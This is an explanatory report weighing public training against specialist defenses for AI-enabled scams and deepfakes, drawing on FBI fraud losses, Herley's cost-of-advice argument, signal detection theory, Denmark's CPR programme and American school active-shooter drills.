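# Public training versus specialist defense against AI-enabled scams, deepfakes and manipulation

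## What public training and specialist defense can each do

AI-enabled fraud and manipulation is any scheme that uses artificial intelligence to deceive or steer people, such as a chatbot that writes a scammer's messages, a cloned voice on the phone, or a realistic fake video of a politician (a deepfake). Governments, companies and charities protect people from it in two broad ways. Public training means teaching or warning ordinary people so that they can protect themselves or others, through campaigns, lessons, games, drills or labels. Specialist defense means protection by people or systems whose job it is, such as spam filters, bank checks, platform rules, police and emergency services.

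Public training and specialist defense compete for money and time. An hour-long course for everyone takes an hour from each person, including the large majority whom no scammer would have fooled that year. A filter takes almost none of its users' time, but it stops only what its designers knew to look for and does little for someone already on the phone with a scammer. Researchers in road safety, occupational health and computer security debated the same choice long before voice cloning, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

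### How much AI-enabled fraud there is

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from people in the United States. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that complainants reported losing to all internet crime.

Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI-related total. In these scams, a stranger or a fake video of a celebrity lures the victim to a bogus trading platform, and AI lets one criminal operation hold thousands of different-looking conversations at once. AI-related fraud against businesses by email and voice accounts for another $30 million, and calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress account for just over $5 million. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the total.

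The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it contains any reference to AI, so the count can include victims who merely suspect that a chatbot wrote the messages and miss those who never thought of AI. It probably misses many more cases than it wrongly includes. Investment fraud of all kinds cost complainants $8.6 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between that and the $632 million as a sign that many victims do not realize how far AI was involved. The count also omits people who never complain to the FBI, and AARP, the American association for older people, notes that victims often underreport fraud. The label was new in 2025, so it shows no trend, and the breakdown by type of crime covers only about $799 million of the $893 million. Dollar losses also don't measure manipulation that takes nobody's money, such as a deepfake that changes a vote.

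### Mixtures of the two

One option between training everyone and leaving the work to specialists is to train only the people at high risk. *Routing Cybersecurity Awareness Training by FFM Personality Trait* (2026), a study of matching security lessons to employees' personalities, cites work by Lawson and colleagues in which a stable minority of staff kept clicking malicious links in repeated tests, despite training. Where a few people account for much of the risk, most of the time spent training the whole staff goes to people who would have been fine without it. But the high-risk people are hard to identify beforehand, and the same result suggests that more of the standard training may not help them.

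The other way to combine the two is for a specialist to coach a layperson in the moment, as when an emergency dispatcher talks a caller through first aid or a bank employee phones a customer before a large transfer leaves the account. The layperson is there to act and the specialist knows what to do, so the layperson doesn't have to remember training from years ago. This works only if the two are in contact in time.

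### Active and passive protection

William Haddon, an American physician who led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, drew a distinction between active and passive protection that applies to much of this subject. Active protection works only if the person at risk does something each time, while passive protection requires no action from them. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) illustrates this with drinking water, which a city can either purify itself or tell every household to boil. Seat belts are active protection and airbags are passive. Haddon and his co-author Susan Baker, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins, preferred passive protection wherever it was feasible.

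There was evidence that persuasion did little to increase seat belt use. Researchers tested a television campaign for seat belts in a community with two separate television cables. Households on one cable saw professionally made messages many times, but their belt use did not rise. Showing the campaign nationally would have cost about $7 million. Buzzers and warning lights in 1972 cars made no substantial difference either, because most people found ways around them. Manufacturers then fitted 1974 models with a lock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. About half of the drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. Forcing the action therefore worked better than advice, but it still left almost half the drivers unprotected.

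Baker and Haddon also argued that the main cause of road crashes does not show where the best remedy lies. Drunkenness causes many crashes, but a guardrail or an airbag protects drivers whether they are drunk, inexperienced or have a burst tire. The same reasoning applies to fraud, where people often infer that victims need teaching because they click the link or send the money. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer protects a customer whatever story the criminal told.

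Baker and Haddon divided an injury into phases before, during and after the event, with different countermeasures in each. Fraud can be divided the same way. A filter can stop the message from arriving, a bank can question the payment while the victim is making it, and investigators can try to recover the money afterward. Most public training applies only to the middle phase, when the target is under the most pressure.

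None of this amounts to a case against all training. Looking back in 1980, Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, wrote that measures aimed at individuals still have a place, provided they meet the same standard as any other measure, which is how far they reduce the harm to society. The line between active and passive is also less clean than the water example suggests. *Environmental measures to improve pedestrian safety in low- and middle-income countries*, a review of road-safety research, found that traffic lights at crossings, a passive measure on paper, had different effects depending on whether road users obeyed them. A bank's warning screen has the same weakness. (The review also reports that earlier ones had found no evidence from randomized trials that road-safety education reduces injuries.)

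### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety turned a similar idea into an official ranking. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American government's institute for occupational safety research, orders protective measures by their general effectiveness:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard altogether.
2. Substitution: use something safer in its place.
3. Engineering controls: put a barrier, a guard or ventilation between the hazard and the worker.
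4. Administrative controls: change how people work. Training belongs here.
5. Personal protective equipment: gloves, respirators, hard hats.

The top three rank higher because they need little human action to work, while the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. NIOSH adds that engineering controls can cost more at first but tend to cost less to run, especially where they protect many people.

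The hierarchy of controls used in workplace safety applies roughly to fraud. Police who close a scam center eliminate a hazard, and a company that replaces passwords with a login method that a fake website cannot capture substitutes a safer process. Filters and payment delays are engineering controls, and lessons about suspicious messages rank fourth. But solvent fumes do not change when an engineer installs a ventilation hood, while criminals study filters and change their messages to get past them. A technical barrier against fraud therefore needs constant maintenance and may become less effective than training at any time. Training also needs updating, which is often harder because nobody can retrain a population as quickly as a company can update a filter.

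A workplace also has one employer who controls the hazard and can order the remedy. In a fraud, the telephone company, the social media platform and the bank each control one step, and none of them necessarily bears the loss. The measure that should rank first may therefore be one that no single party has a reason to pay for.

Measures from different levels of the ranking can be combined. OSHA's *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2025), a worksheet from the American workplace safety regulator, points out that employers often have to combine methods, and that even an exhaust system requires training. Similarly, a customer who doesn't know what the bank's delay is for may talk the clerk out of it.

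### What advice costs the people who follow it

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made the sharpest case against training everyone. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that people who choose weak passwords and ignore warnings are behaving rationally, because following security advice would burden them more than the crimes do. Security experts had long blamed this behavior on laziness.

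His reasoning fits in one line. Suppose that a fraction *p* of users fall victim to some attack each year, that each victim suffers a harm *H*, and that a piece of advice lowers the risk by Δ*p*. The advice is worth following only if

cost per user < Δ*p* × *H*.

Everyone bears the burden on the left side, usually every day. The right side is small when victims are rare, and even perfect advice cannot save more than *p* × *H*.

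Herley then applied the argument to phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted organization to steal passwords or money. He estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, any advice that takes more than about 2.6 minutes a year therefore costs more than it can save. The result is similar when losses are counted in time. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and if each spent ten hours clearing up, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Herley valued that daily minute, across the population and at twice the minimum wage, at $15.9 billion a year.

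One of Herley's premises does not carry over to AI-enabled fraud. Herley could assume that banks refunded nearly all the losses, since American rules limit a customer's liability for transfers the customer did not authorize. But victims of investment scams send the money themselves. The amounts lost have also changed, and repeating Herley's calculation with the FBI's figures gives very different results for different threats. The table keeps his figures of 180 million users, which is low for today, and $7.25 an hour. The last column shows the most time each user could sensibly spend in a year if the effort prevented every reported loss.

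| Reported losses in 2025 | Per user | Most time worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime, $20.9 billion | $116 | 16 hours |
| AI-related, $893 million | $5 | 41 minutes |
| Cloned-voice distress calls, about $5 million | 3 cents | 14 seconds |

The first row includes business losses, and all three leave out fear, shame and unreported cases. Even so, a ten-minute lesson for everybody on cloned voices alone would pay for itself only if true losses were more than forty times the reported ones and the lesson prevented all of them. A lesson that helps against many kinds of fraud is far more likely to pay for itself.

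The argument is also strongest against daily chores. A rule that applies only when somebody asks for money takes almost no effort the rest of the time, so Herley's objection to it is weak. He still saw a use for advice, but wanted less of it, ranked by priority and aimed at the people at risk. He praised a program that replaces phishing pages, once discovered, with a short lesson. Only people who have just clicked a real fraudulent link see the lesson, so it takes no time from anyone else.

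### How to tell whether training works

Many evaluations of training rely on quizzes, which are the weakest evidence available. Herley cites a paper by Anandpara and colleagues whose title states its finding: "Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability." Behavior is better evidence than quiz answers, and losses are better still, but victims are rare. At Herley's rate of 0.37% a year, three or four of every 1,000 untrained people would become victims, and if training halved that number, researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from luck. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting such a halving takes roughly 13,000 people in each group. Few researchers can afford a trial that large, so many use simulated attacks or headline ratings instead.

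A trial also needs a control group of similar people who get no training, because scams, news coverage and filters all change while a course is running. In the seat-belt study, the second television cable provided the control group. A trial also needs a follow-up months later to measure decay, the loss of the effect over time. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) cites a recommendation to repeat security training at least every six months, which would mean paying for a course at least twice a year indefinitely.

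The subtlest requirement concerns what counts as improvement. Discrimination is the ability to tell fraudulent or fake items from genuine ones. Response bias is a general leaning toward answering "fake" or "real", whatever the item. People who come out of a course calling everything fake will catch more fakes, and they will also raise more false alarms, which are genuine messages, calls, images or claims wrongly rejected. (Psychologists who study fake news often use "false alarm" for the opposite mistake, believing a fake.)

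An invented example shows how easily a bias toward suspicion can be mistaken for skill at detecting fraud. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are fraudulent, and training raises the detection rate from 60% to 70% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%.

| Expected number per 1,000 messages | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, of 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Frauds missed | 4 | 3 |
| Genuine messages rejected, of 990 | 99 | 148.5 |

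The trainees catch one more fraud and reject about 50 more genuine messages. A press release could truthfully describe this result as a ten-percentage-point rise in detection.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, separates the two effects. Its standard index of discrimination, *d′*, is the detection rate's position on the bell curve minus the false-alarm rate's position. Before training, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, and afterward it is 0.52 − (−1.04) = 1.56. Discrimination barely improved, so nearly all of the apparent gain comes from a greater readiness to say "fraud". If detection had risen to 70% with false alarms still at 10%, *d′* would have been 1.81.

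A shift in bias can still be worthwhile if frauds are expensive and mistakes are cheap. If each wrongly rejected message wastes ten minutes, valued at $14.50 an hour, the 50 extra rejections cost about $120. That is worth paying to stop a theft of several thousand dollars. With one fraud per 1,000 messages instead of ten, however, the trainees would reject about 500 more genuine messages for each additional fraud they caught, at a cost of about $1,200. Training is therefore harder to justify when fraud is rare, as in Herley's inequality. Some false alarms also do far more harm than wasting ten minutes, such as when a patient refuses to believe a real call from the hospital.

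Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, make the same point about news. Blanket skepticism lowers belief in the false claim that 5G towers cause COVID-19, but also in the true claim that vaccination protects against serious illness. Since most people see more true news than false, an intervention that makes them doubt both equally is likely to do net harm at scale. Test design can also produce misleading results. An earlier study found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing a game that teaches them to recognize fake news, but every player saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their 150 participants, they found no improvement, which suggests that the second set may have been easier. However, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues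 (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analyzed 33 experiments on such training, with 37,025 participants, and found that it did improve people's ability to tell true news from false.

### Five questions for any threat

The choice between public training and specialist defense depends on the same five questions, whether the threat is a cardiac arrest in Denmark or a persuasive chatbot.

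1. Who is present in time to act? If harm arrives within minutes and only bystanders or the victim are there, specialists can help only from a distance or afterward. A fraud that unfolds over weeks, through several banks and platforms, gives them many chances.
2. Is there a simple action that still works when the attacker adapts? Advice to look for spelling mistakes expires once a chatbot writes the message. Hanging up and calling a known number does not depend on how good the fake is.
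3. Does the skill last? A skill that fades in months needs refreshers, and each one costs the whole population its time again.
4. What does the training cost, harms included? Hours and fees are the visible part. Backfire, meaning a measured harm that the training causes, belongs in the account too: distress, overconfidence, more failures than before, disbelief of true things.
5. What could a specialist do instead? Training that beats doing nothing may still lose to a payment delay or a blocked number, and the comparison has to include what the specialist would cost, how many legitimate payments and calls the system would stop, and whether anyone has the power to make the bank or the telephone company act.

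## Teaching Denmark to give CPR

The strongest case for training a whole population comes from cardiac arrest, in which the heart suddenly stops pumping and the brain runs short of oxygen. Anyone nearby can give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing hard on the chest, with or without rescue breaths, to keep some blood moving. An electric shock from a defibrillator can then restore a normal rhythm in some patients. About four-fifths of Danish adults have taken a course in these skills, and Denmark has kept a register of cardiac arrests since 2001, so researchers can check what happened to the patients.

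### Why minutes matter

Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival*, report that the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% for each minute without CPR or a shock, but by only 3 or 4% a minute with immediate CPR. Compounded over eight minutes, those rates leave about three-quarters of the original chance with CPR and about half without it. Goto, Funada and Goto (2018), in *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention*, found that each extra minute of ambulance response time lowered the odds of surviving with good brain function by about 11% in 553,426 Japanese cases.

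In Denmark, the median time between the emergency call and the arrival of the first vehicle is eight minutes, according to Dansk Hjertestopregister (2024), the national cardiac arrest registry. This excludes the time it takes someone to notice the collapse and find a phone. Three-quarters of the arrests happen in homes, including nursing homes. More ambulances would help, but no affordable number would put a crew within two minutes of every home.

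Patients survive more often when an emergency crew is already there than when a bystander gives CPR. In *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest account for survival differences*, a comparison of witnessed arrests, 27.3% of patients survived for 30 days if the crew saw the collapse, 17.5% if a bystander saw it and gave CPR, and 5.0% if a bystander saw it and gave none.

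### What Denmark did from 2005

A 2005 law required schools to teach CPR at least once before pupils finished middle school. But eight years later, fewer than 30% of students had completed the training (Grabmayr, Andelius and colleagues, 2022, *Contemporary levels of cardiopulmonary resuscitation training in Denmark*). One likely reason is that Denmark had no systematic CPR training for teachers, a gap that *A qualitative study to identify barriers to deployment and student training* describes.

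The rule for new drivers worked much better. In October 2006 the government began phasing in a compulsory first-aid course for driver's license applicants. The course lasts at least four hours and teaches a fixed sequence: check that the scene is safe, check for a response, open the airway, look for normal breathing, call the emergency number, send someone for a defibrillator, and start compressions and breaths. In Grabmayr's 2018 survey, 55% of people aged 18 to 29 had learned CPR this way. Adults overall had most often learned it at work, which left out many of the unemployed and self-employed.

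Denmark also gave bystanders more support. A program that began in 2004 linked public defibrillators to the emergency dispatch centers, so dispatchers could direct callers to the nearest one. In 2011 the centers began having health professionals answer calls and follow a standard protocol for coaching callers through CPR. A phone app that sends volunteers to nearby cardiac arrests started around Copenhagen in 2017 and covered the country by 2020.

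### What happened to survival

Wissenberg, Lippert and colleagues (2013), in *Association of National Initiatives to Improve Cardiac Arrest Management*, followed 19,468 cardiac arrest patients from 2001 to 2010. They excluded arrests that ambulance crews witnessed and those without a presumed heart-related cause. The share of patients who received bystander CPR rose from 21.1% to 44.9%, and 30-day survival rose from 3.5% to 10.8%. Bystanders still rarely used defibrillators, doing so for 2.2% of patients in 2010.

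Among patients whose collapse somebody witnessed, 19.4% survived with bystander CPR and 6.1% without it. Wissenberg and colleagues express this as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no difference. The odds of survival are the number of patients who live divided by the number who die, so they are 19.4 to 80.6 (0.24) with CPR and 6.1 to 93.9 (0.065) without. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.7. This overstates the difference in the chance of survival, which was about 3.2 times as high with CPR.

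In a later study, *Training in Basic Life Support and Bystander-Performed Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Survival*, Jensen, Ersbøll and colleagues (2023) compared 51,057 cardiac arrests between 2005 and 2019 with the number of people who took a CPR course each year. They counted 2.7 million course certificates, after reducing the total to account for people who earned more than one. Each 5% rise in course participation was associated with 1.14 times the odds of survival. If 10% of patients survived to begin with, the survival rate would rise to 11.2%.

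The "5%" only makes sense as five percentage points of the population. By Jensen's counts, annual attendance rose from roughly 0.5% of Danes in 2005 to roughly 5% at its peak in 2008, so the whole launch of the program amounts to about one five-point increase. An odds ratio of 1.14 would raise the 2005 survival rate of 4.5% to 5.1%, but actual survival in 2008 was 8.4%. Under this reading of the model, that year's courses account for only a small part of the improvement.

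Jensen and colleagues also estimated how much of the link between courses and survival bystander CPR explained, by measuring how much the link shrank once their model accounted for CPR. It shrank by an estimated 39%, with an uncertainty interval from 5 to 82%. They suggest that the other 61% comes from skills such as recognizing an arrest sooner and calling for help faster, but it could just as well come from anything else that improved in Denmark over the same years.

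### Whether the courses caused the improvement

Both studies are observational, and Wissenberg and colleagues say a causal relationship is uncertain because several reforms happened at once. Selected years from Jensen's data show how hard it is to separate the effects of these reforms.

| Year | Course certificates | Bystander CPR | 30-day survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 35,000 | 27.0% | 4.5% |
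| 2008 | 382,500 | 36.5% | 8.4% |
| 2010 | 255,000 | 43.6% | 8.8% |
| 2011 | 352,450 | 57.9% | 8.8% |
| 2015 | 249,250 | 70.0% | 9.3% |
| 2016 | 226,715 | 78.2% | 13.5% |
| 2019 | 239,160 | 80.0% | 14.4% |

Certificates peaked in 2008, but survival kept rising for another decade. Courses could still have contributed, because the number of people who had ever taken one kept growing, and that total should matter more than yearly attendance. Yearly attendance, which the model uses, is therefore a poor measure. It also has only fifteen values, one per year, so the narrow interval around the 1.14 estimate (1.10 to 1.18) overstates the certainty of the result. The largest one-year rise in survival came in 2016, when the number of recorded cardiac arrests also rose by 40%, and a change in record-keeping probably explains part of the rise in survival.

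Wissenberg's figures give a rough upper limit on how much additional bystander CPR could have raised survival. Suppose CPR caused the entire difference in survival between patients who got it and patients who didn't. This is a generous assumption, because people who collapse in front of helpful strangers differ in other ways. The difference was 13.3 percentage points for witnessed arrests and 3.3 for unwitnessed ones, so giving CPR to another 23.8% of patients would raise survival by between 0.8 and 3.2 points. Survival actually rose by 7.3 points, so more than half of the improvement must have come from something other than additional people giving CPR, such as better CPR or faster ambulances.

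Most of the gain came before patients reached the hospital, so hospital care was probably not the main cause. The share of patients who reached the hospital alive rose from 7.9% to 21.8%, while the share of those patients who lived for 30 days rose only from about 44% to about 50%.

Direct tests of teaching CPR have had disappointing results. *Community Initiatives to Promote Basic Life Support Implementation* (Scapigliati, Zace and colleagues, 2021) describes a Danish project that trained 35,002 schoolchildren, who then taught their families, but the rate of bystander CPR did not rise. After a local Danish campaign with courses and television broadcasts, bystander CPR rose from 47% to 70%. Survival went from 4.6% to 6.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce among 214 patients.

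The most important recent evidence comes from RACE-CARS, a North Carolina trial that combined community education with changes to the emergency services. *Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival after cardiac arrest* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that survival did not improve. That result is a reason to doubt that another country could match Denmark's survival rate by copying its program. It doesn't settle whether CPR itself works, because a program can fail by not getting bystanders to act.

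Bystander CPR itself has also shown little benefit in a few studies. *Enhancing Bystander Intervention*, a Slovenian analysis, found almost no benefit and tentatively attributes this to poor-quality CPR. *Epidemiology and outcomes of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests at sport and recreational events* found no independent link between bystander CPR and survival at English sports events, but so many patients received CPR that few were left for comparison. Neither study outweighs the much larger Danish and Japanese datasets, but they are a reason to care about how well people do CPR as well as how many try.

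### Dispatchers who coach the caller

A rival explanation for the Danish numbers is that they are due in large part to dispatchers. In dispatcher-assisted CPR, the person who answers the emergency call recognizes that the patient is in cardiac arrest and talks the caller through the compressions, so the caller doesn't need to have taken a course.

Bystander CPR rose by 14 points in 2011, its largest rise in any single year. This fits the timing of the national protocol, which began that year. Jensen estimates that about 72,000 more people took a course in 2011 than in 2010, but they were less than 2% of the population, too few to account for a change of that size. Survival stayed at 8.8%, although random variation between years could hide a gain of about a point.

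Evidence from individual calls supports the same conclusion. Eberhard and colleagues include data from the Copenhagen region in 2013, where 357 of the 548 patients who received bystander CPR (65%) got it from someone following a dispatcher's instructions. Of those patients, 16.7% survived, compared with 27.2% of patients whose helpers started unprompted. But the unprompted helpers were more likely to have seen the collapse. After adjustment for that and a few other differences, the data showed no clear advantage for either group.

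Four of the 14 observational studies in the review reported how many patients left the hospital with good brain function. The median share was 7.0% with coached CPR, 7.5% with unprompted CPR and 4.4% with none. In adjusted comparisons, the gap between coached and unprompted CPR varied. The two were practically equal in Arizona. In the largest dataset, from Japan, the odds of a good outcome were 125% higher with CPR that began before any coaching than with no CPR, and 30% higher with coached CPR.

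One plausible reason is delay, since a trained bystander can recognize the arrest and start at once, while an untrained one has to describe the scene, wait for the dispatcher to understand it and listen to instructions. Coaching also fails when the caller can't or won't give CPR. In the five studies that reported the figure, instructions led to CPR in a median of 70% of attempts. Barham, Bailey and Graham (2019), in *Does dispatcher-assisted bystander CPR improve outcomes from adult out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, likewise found that results varied where emergency services introduced coaching.

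Nobody can yet say how much of the Danish gain came from dispatchers and how much from courses, because the registry doesn't record which bystanders had taken a course. Many of the coached callers in Copenhagen probably had. Coaching and courses also complement each other. CPR skills fade without practice, and guidelines recommend retraining every year or two, yet most Danes in Grabmayr's survey had last trained more than ten years earlier. A dispatcher can supply the steps a caller has forgotten. For a country that has neither, coaching is probably the better one to fund first, since it reaches every caller from the day it begins and takes no time from anyone else.

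### Why the training was worth its cost

A four-hour course costs far more than the security advice that Herley objected to. The 239,160 certificates of 2019 represent at least 957,000 hours, or about $13.9 million at $14.50 an hour, before instructors' fees. Denmark had 636 survivors in 2024, according to *Hjerteløbertal for årets første halvår* (2026), a status report from TrygFonden, the foundation behind the volunteer app. If the courses saved only 50 of them, the time cost is about $280,000 per life. If they saved five, it is $2.8 million. The training can therefore be worthwhile even if most of the survivors would have lived without it, though the North Carolina result means that the number it saved could be very small.

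Further gains look harder to get. In the United States, where bystanders give CPR to about 42% of patients, 10.5% survived to leave the hospital in 2025, according to the national registry CARES (2026). In Denmark in 2023, 75.9% of patients received CPR before the ambulance arrived and 14.4% survived for 30 days, a rate that had been flat for five years. The Danish registry now recommends that courses focus more on recognizing an arrest, because people who have taken a course still struggle to recognize one in the moment. In TrygFonden's December 2025 survey, 81% of adults had taken a course and 56% felt ready to act.

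CPR has unusually favorable answers to most of the five questions that apply to any threat. Someone who learned compressions in 2006 can still use them, even though the guidelines have changed in detail. There is also no adversary, such as a scammer, who adapts to what people learned in last year's course. False alarms do relatively little harm. Unneeded compressions can bruise or break ribs, but a person in cardiac arrest can die while a bystander waits to be certain. Dispatchers called off 20% of the volunteer alerts in the first half of 2026, some because the patient was not in cardiac arrest, and this usually did no more than interrupt the volunteers' evening.

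Above all, the patient depends for the first few minutes on whoever is already in the room, because nobody else can get there in time. Even the volunteers Denmark recruited to beat the ambulance take about three and a half minutes to arrive after the alert. ICT&amp;health's *CPR alert app fails to improve emergency response in trial* (2026) describes a trial of a similar app that found no significant increase in bystander CPR or defibrillator use.

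## Active-shooter drills in schools and skid training for new drivers

CPR courses take time but rarely hurt people, while some other safety training does more harm. Active-shooter drills, in which American schools rehearse for an attack by someone with a gun, can frighten children, sometimes badly. Skid training, in which new drivers practice controlling a sliding car, can leave them more confident without making them safer. Distress and overconfidence call for different remedies.

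### From storybooks to fake blood

Schools use the term "active-shooter drill" for very different activities. The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a report requested by Congress and written by a committee of 14 experts, covers the whole range. In the mildest version, a teacher reads a storybook or talks the class through the plan. In a lockdown drill, the teacher locks the door and turns off the lights, and everyone moves out of sight and keeps quiet. Options-based programs such as ALICE (alert, lockdown, inform, counter, evacuate) teach people to choose between escaping, barricading the room and, as a last resort, resisting the attacker. The most realistic drills are simulations, in which someone may play the gunman, fire blanks or try the classroom doors, and volunteers may wear fake blood. Some schools have run simulations without warning.

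A school drill can deceive students even without blank ammunition. One kindergartner told a journalist about hiding in a crowded closet from a stranger who was actually the principal in a wig.

In the 2021–22 school year, 95.5% of American public schools practiced lockdown with their pupils, according to the National Academies. Drills that simulate an attack are much rarer. In a national survey of about 1,000 teachers, 6% said that drills at their school in 2022–23 included the sound of gunfire, 5% reported blanks and 1% reported fake blood. About 50 million children attend American public schools, so even 6% could mean three million children, though some of these drills may have involved only staff. Missouri law requires all school staff to take part in simulated attacks led by police.

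### What the National Academies found about distress

A National Academies committee looked for every study of how active-shooter drills affect the mental health of pupils and staff, and found fewer than two dozen. People generally felt better prepared afterward, but they also showed more fear, anxiety and avoidance. The committee reported that 10% to 65% of pupils reacted badly, depending on the study.

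The low end of that range, 10%, comes from a survey of about 1,250 pupils whose teachers had only discussed the ALICE program with them. The highest figures come from a text-message poll of 815 people aged 14 to 24, some of whom may have been recalling drills from years earlier. About half said that drills had made them feel unsafe or scared, and another 15% reported feelings such as sadness or helplessness.

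The committee considered most of the research weak. Only one study, of 74 pupils, had a control group. The drill made no detectable difference to their anxiety, but a study that small could reliably detect only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, which would be a very large effect for a 30-minute lesson. A single team in central New York produced more than a third of the studies. Its surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each pupil's answers before and after a drill. The team's results also conflict. In three of four studies, pupils felt less safe at school after two drills, yet pupils at a rural high school were slightly less anxious after one drill.

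Many people probably don't react much to drills either way. In the national survey, 69% of teachers said drills had not changed how safe they felt. But 29% knew of pupils at their school who had suffered trauma or heightened anxiety after a drill. The share of pupils harmed could be much lower than 29%, since one distressed child in a school of 500 is enough for a teacher to answer yes. This suggests that a school-wide average can hide serious harm to a few children.

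The National Academies committee wants states to ban realistic, high-intensity simulations and any deception about whether an attack is real. It also advises schools never to include pupils in simulations or require all staff to join them, which conflicts with Missouri's law. It urges caution with options-based training. It supports discussion and calm rehearsal of fixed steps, with advance notice to parents, adjustments for disabled pupils and time to talk afterward.

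These recommendations rest on child development research and agreement among professional bodies, because hardly anyone has tested which parts of a drill cause the harm. That is a reasonable basis for a ban when realism carries an obvious risk and has no demonstrated benefit for pupils. In the brief *Lockdown Drills*, Schildkraut (2022), a criminologist on the New York team, points out that schools practice evacuations without setting fires. The committee did not judge whether drills save lives or schools should abandon them, because Congress had not asked it to.

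### Measuring anxiety from social media

The most alarming figures come from researchers at Georgia Tech and Everytown, a gun violence prevention organization, who found that signs of stress and anxiety rose by 42% and signs of depression by 39% after drills at 114 schools. The figures first appeared in Everytown's *Active Shooter Drills Could Further Increase Depression, Stress, Anxiety for Months* (2020), and a journal published the full study in 2021.

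The researchers asked volunteers in a gun violence prevention group for the dates of drills at their local schools. They collected nearly 28 million posts, almost all from Twitter, by people who followed a school's account or lived in its district. The posts ran from 90 days before each drill to 90 days after it. The researchers labeled each post using software trained to distinguish posts in Reddit forums about anxiety, stress and depression from ordinary posts. On average, the software labeled 28.1% of posts as stressed or anxious before the drills and 39.9% after them. The average share labeled as depressed rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Both shares barely changed in a random sample of Twitter posts from elsewhere.

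This method has the advantages of covering 33 states, following people for three months and not relying on children to fill in a questionnaire while their teacher watches. But the software only classifies writing style and cannot diagnose anyone. It labeled more than a quarter of posts as stressed or anxious before the drills.

The researchers also could not tell who had been through a drill. The sample included anyone in the district with a Twitter account, about 542,000 users or roughly 4,800 for each school, so most of them were probably not pupils or staff. This makes the size of the effect hard to believe. If a drill made an extra quarter of the affected people's posts sound anxious, those people would have to write almost half of all the posts (0.118 ÷ 0.25 = 0.47) to raise the overall share of anxious posts by 11.8 percentage points.

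Something besides the drills probably contributed, because both increases fell to about 30% when the researchers left out schools in states that had a mass shooting during the period. The school calendar could also matter. For a drill early in the fall, the study compares summer posts with term-time ones, and random Twitter users don't share that calendar. The National Academies also note that gun violence activists chose the schools and that nobody recorded what happened in each drill. The study justifies looking for lasting distress with better methods, but it doesn't show that drills made 40% more children anxious, or that a quiet lockdown does as much harm as a simulation.

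### Locked doors and practiced lockdowns

The best argument for lockdown drills is that locked doors protect people. The commission that investigated the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School heard evidence that no school shooter had ever breached a locked classroom door. Schildkraut counts three school shootings in which people died behind locked doors, but the lock did not fail in any of them. One gunman shot out the window beside the door, another had locked himself in with hostages, and a third fired through the glass in the doors.

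Schildkraut also describes an analysis of 498 mass shootings and attempts between 1966 and 2019 at 561 sites, 93 of them schools. Schools that locked down had 60% fewer casualties and 79% fewer deaths at the scene than schools that didn't. These numbers probably exaggerate the benefit. A gunman who shoots many people in the first minute leaves no time for a lockdown, so some of the worst attacks may count as attacks without one. The comparison also doesn't separate lockdowns that people had practiced from those they hadn't. At Columbine High School in 1999, hundreds of people locked themselves into rooms even though the school had no formal procedure for intruders.

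Practice improves performance. In the New York district, which has more than 21,000 pupils, observers checked each classroom during drills over four years. The share of rooms that completed every step rose from 27.7% before training to 54.4% after one session and 81.1% after several more drills. It then stayed near 80%, probably because the schools kept drilling. But most teachers were already locking their doors before the training, and Schildkraut considers that the most important step. The gains came mainly from turning off lights, hiding and ignoring knocks at the door.

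The evidence for options-based training is more mixed. Schildkraut and Nickerson's *Should We or Shouldn't We?* describes an experiment in which fewer adults were hit by an attacker with an airsoft gun when they used ALICE tactics. In a separate test with video and audio scenarios, school staff with options-based training misjudged almost twice as many critical steps as untrained staff. Some chose to attack anyone shown with a gun, regardless of the situation. This looks like response bias, and a false alarm about a shooter has far worse consequences than one in a fraud quiz.

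### How rare the hazard is

The Washington Post has counted nearly 400,000 pupils exposed to gun violence at school since Columbine. Averaged over 26 years and 50 million pupils, that is about one child in 3,250 each year, or one in 250 over 13 years of schooling. Most of those children were not shot. The 2022 attack in Uvalde, Texas, killed 21 people. Even if an attack that deadly happened every year, a pupil's annual risk of being killed in one would be about one in 2.4 million.

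A child who has two drills a year will go through 26 over 13 years of school, so even a small harm per drill adds up. If 10% of pupils reacted badly, the lowest figure in the National Academies' range, that would be five million children.

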